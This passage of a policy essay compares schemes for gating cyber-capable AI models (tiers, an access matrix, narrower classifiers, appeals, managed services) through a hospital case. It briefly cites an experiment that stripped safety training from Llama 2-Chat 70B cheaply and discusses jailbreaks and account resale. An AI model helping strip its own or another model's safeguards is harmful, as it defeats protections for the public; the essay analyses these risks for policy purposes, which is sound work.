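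Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. This supports their case for keeping dangerous weights private, because a safety test of the published model reveals little about altered copies. The experiment doesn't test the tiers, identity checks or logging in their scheme. Toh and Jain concede that weights leak, that some developers will publish them anyway, and that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands.

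### The Access Assessment Matrix

An earlier design is more a way of making developers explain their choices than a set of tiers. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposed a grid whose rows are four groups of users: governments and safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, researchers, and the public. The columns are four ways to use a model: a chat window, an API, an API that lets users retrain the model, and a download of the weights.

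For each of the 16 combinations, the developer records whether strong evidence supports access, the question needs more research, or the harms might outweigh the benefits. The developer might, for instance, let researchers use the API but not retrain the model, because retraining can remove refusals. The developer also commits in advance to conditions for widening or withdrawing access. Downloads need the most caution because nobody can withdraw them.

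The grid would need more columns to describe today's tiers, because Fable and Mythos are both available through an API and would share a column despite their different safeguards.

Kembery and Reed used hypothetical values in their example and acknowledged a general lack of evidence about the risks and benefits of different kinds of access. *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, contains a similar grid based on expert meetings, interviews and a survey, so it records informed opinion rather than measured harm.

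### How the designs handle the five problems

| Problem | Differential access | Multi-tiered model | Access matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | Widen access when open-weight models catch up | Keep frontier weights private | No specific answer |
| Jailbreaks | Filters, or a version limited to security work | Only identified users reach frontier models | Test how each kind of access affects safeguards |
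| Resale | Identity checks and monitoring | Identity checks and logs | No specific answer |
| Leaks from approved users | Security standards, or doing the work without handing over the model | Logs and the power to revoke access | Advance conditions for withdrawal |
| Exclusion | Reach weaker defenders through their suppliers | Open access to less capable models | Published reasons that outsiders can contest |

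None of the three designs can stop a foreign developer from publishing the weights of a strong model, so switching remains the hardest problem for all of them. Differential access and the multi-tiered model both rely on identity checks to prevent resale, but resellers can borrow or buy identities. OpenAI tells applicants in the Japanese version of its enterprise application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

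### Narrower classifiers

A developer could also improve its current tiers without adopting a new design. Narrower classifiers exclude fewer honest users and give them less reason to try jailbreaks. Fewer people may then need special approval, which would leave fewer approved accounts to steal.

A narrower filter may miss more dangerous requests. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A broad classifier catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 harmless requests. A narrower one wrongly blocks only about 5,000 but lets through two more dangerous requests. That may be a good trade if those two requests concern flaws that scanners already detect, but a terrible one if they concern a pandemic virus.

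To judge such a change, outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests each version misses. They can't tell this from the drop in Fable's blocks that Anthropic reported.

### A published schedule

A developer could announce when each group will get access. IAPS suggests that developers across the industry give major software makers 90 days to search their own products with a new model. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it or never releasing a model.

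A 90-day window would use up much of the restricted model's lead over open-weight models. If that lead is four months, hospitals and other later users get about one month with the restricted model before attackers can download something similar; if it is seven months, they get about four. Software makers could therefore start first, with the companies that protect hospitals joining well before the 90 days end.

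A fixed date for wider access helps organisations plan their budgets and staffing, but it may arrive before important repairs are ready. The developer could instead tie wider access to an event, such as an open-weight model matching the restricted one in independent hacking tests. After that, the developer would need a new justification for keeping the restriction.

### Published criteria and a right of appeal

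Anthropic already publishes some of its criteria. Its *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, lists reasons Anthropic might reject an organisation, including work that isn't mainly defensive, an identity it can't confirm, and customers who are mostly military, intelligence or police bodies. For the highest of the programme's three levels, Anthropic reviews each organisation with the US government. According to its account of its identity checks, Anthropic can look up identity records when it reviews an appeal, but the programme's published rules describe no way to appeal a rejection.

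In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported passing the identity check but failing verification. OpenAI's support staff replied that the process "does not support retries or appeals" and that they could neither explain nor override the result. The researcher suspected a bug, since a colleague on the same team had passed after several attempts. In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a user described losing access a day after approval. These complaints don't show how often such errors happen, but they do show that a user who loses access through an error may have no way to correct it.

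A useful appeals process would give rejected applicants a reason, a deadline and a reviewer who didn't make the original decision. It would also give impostors a second try, so the developer could require new evidence with each appeal. IAPS suggests that a third party could run the approvals, partly because some applicants compete with the developer.

Approval for access may still not lead to use. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. Nine published eligibility criteria, but six didn't state how long access would last. Lavinda also followed her own award of a 25-seat workspace. Her university required a review even for free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting a review, she had received only an automated ticket. One university can't show how common such delays are, but hospitals have their own privacy and purchasing rules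 that could cause similar ones.

### Sharing the results instead of the model

Defenders often need only the output of a strong model. For the most dangerous models, IAPS proposes that the developer or a government keep the model and use it on defenders' behalf, either by reporting the flaws it finds or by staging attacks that imitate a hostile state's.

Anthropic has opened a milder version to security firms. Approved firms can apply to run a managed service, in which their staff use the model on a customer's systems. The customer receives a finished report or repaired code but never prompts the model or sees its raw answers. As of October, Anthropic wasn't yet accepting applications for products that customers operate themselves.

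Customers who don't have their own accounts can't resell them, use them to jailbreak the model or have them stolen. Suppose 500 hospitals need help and each account holder has a 1% annual risk of a breach. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 99% if every hospital has its own account, but about 5% if five security firms hold the accounts and serve all the hospitals.

However, a breach at one firm could expose 100 hospitals' systems, so the average number of hospitals exposed stays at five a year. The arrangement protects the model much better than it protects the hospitals. The firms also hold reports of unfixed flaws, which an intruder could use without any model.

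Cost may be the bigger obstacle. IAPS warns that a developer might charge more for such a service than the neediest organisations can pay.

### A known flaw at a regional hospital

In an invented case, a two-person security team at a regional hospital learns of a flaw in the device that lets doctors log in from home. The manufacturer has published a fix, but installing it will cut off doctors' remote access for several hours. The team has a spare device and wants a working demonstration of the flaw to test whether the hospital's settings expose it and whether a temporary block works. They can't learn either by checking the software version.

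A hospital security team that needs to validate an exploit may not be able to do so with a public-tier account. Anthropic lets anyone use its models to install known patches and sort security alerts, but says its classifiers may interrupt exploit validation. A narrower classifier wouldn't solve this, because an intruder would send the same request.

The hospital can apply for approval, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. In Epoch AI's experiment with recent Firefox fixes, an open-weight model needed as little as 12 hours to build a working attack, so the hospital needs approval before the emergency. An essay in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, proposes emergency enrolment for critical infrastructure operators after a major incident. For this hospital, enrolment would have to begin when the flaw becomes public, before anyone has attacked.

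IAPS's sample scheme allows this kind of demonstration in its middle tier, but a two-person team might not meet the security criteria. The company that manages the hospital's network probably would meet them and could run the test instead. Under Toh and Jain's scheme, an exploration-tier model might be enough for the hospital, since reproducing a known flaw takes less ability than finding a new one. Kembery and Reed's matrix has no obvious row for a hospital, so the developer would have to decide whether to treat the hospital as a trusted partner or a member of the public.

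If the team already has a contract, a managed service suits it best. The security firm tests the spare device, sends a report and recommends a temporary block, and the hospital schedules the repair for a quiet night. Without a contract, the team could download an open-weight model and avoid the wait for approval, but two busy people would have to run the model and contain the exploit themselves.

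An appeal would be most useful before an emergency. If a developer wrongly denied a hospital access in March, the hospital's team could appeal and have the mistake corrected in time for a flaw announced in June.

### Releasing the model to everyone

Some critics would rather drop the tiers and spend more on defence. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, chief information security officer at the security firm Aisle, argues that restricting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. With wide release, nobody has to prove that they deserve access, so a hospital can test its devices without waiting for approval. Approved accounts also stop being a target for attackers.

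The case depends on whether the investment arrives in time. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) calls for a government-backed programme modelled on the US effort to develop Covid-19 vaccines. It would identify the most exposed defenders, build tools they can use, and send engineers to install them. One existing US programme is spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals, and one of its teams is building simulated hospitals for testing.

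But Ee and Kraprayoon want this alongside restricted access. Training security staff can take years, and hospitals need people who can supervise a new tool without disrupting care. Attackers face fewer such delays. Defenders may also be unable to afford access itself. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, puts the cost of running Mythos at roughly 25 times that of smaller models. Wide release is therefore easiest to justify for abilities that attackers can already download, provided that funding for defence starts before the release.

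### Withholding the model until defences are ready

A developer could instead withhold the model from all outsiders until society can withstand its misuse, so that no customer could leak, resell or jailbreak it. This may be the right choice for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since society can prepare by improving ventilation and stockpiling protective equipment without public access to the model.

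Cybersecurity defenders need access to the model to prepare, because they can't repair flaws that nobody has found. IAPS warns of an "offensive overhang", in which attackers build or steal strong tools while defenders have nothing comparable. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for two years, but many elderly people remained poorly protected, and a wave of deaths followed when the controls ended.

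"Ready" would also need a definition, or the developer could keep the model to itself indefinitely. Other developers might not wait either. If Anthropic had shared Mythos Preview with nobody, OpenAI would probably still have released GPT-5.5, a model of similar strength, to the public that same month. Defenders would have lost their head start, and attackers would have gained access to a model of that strength just as soon.
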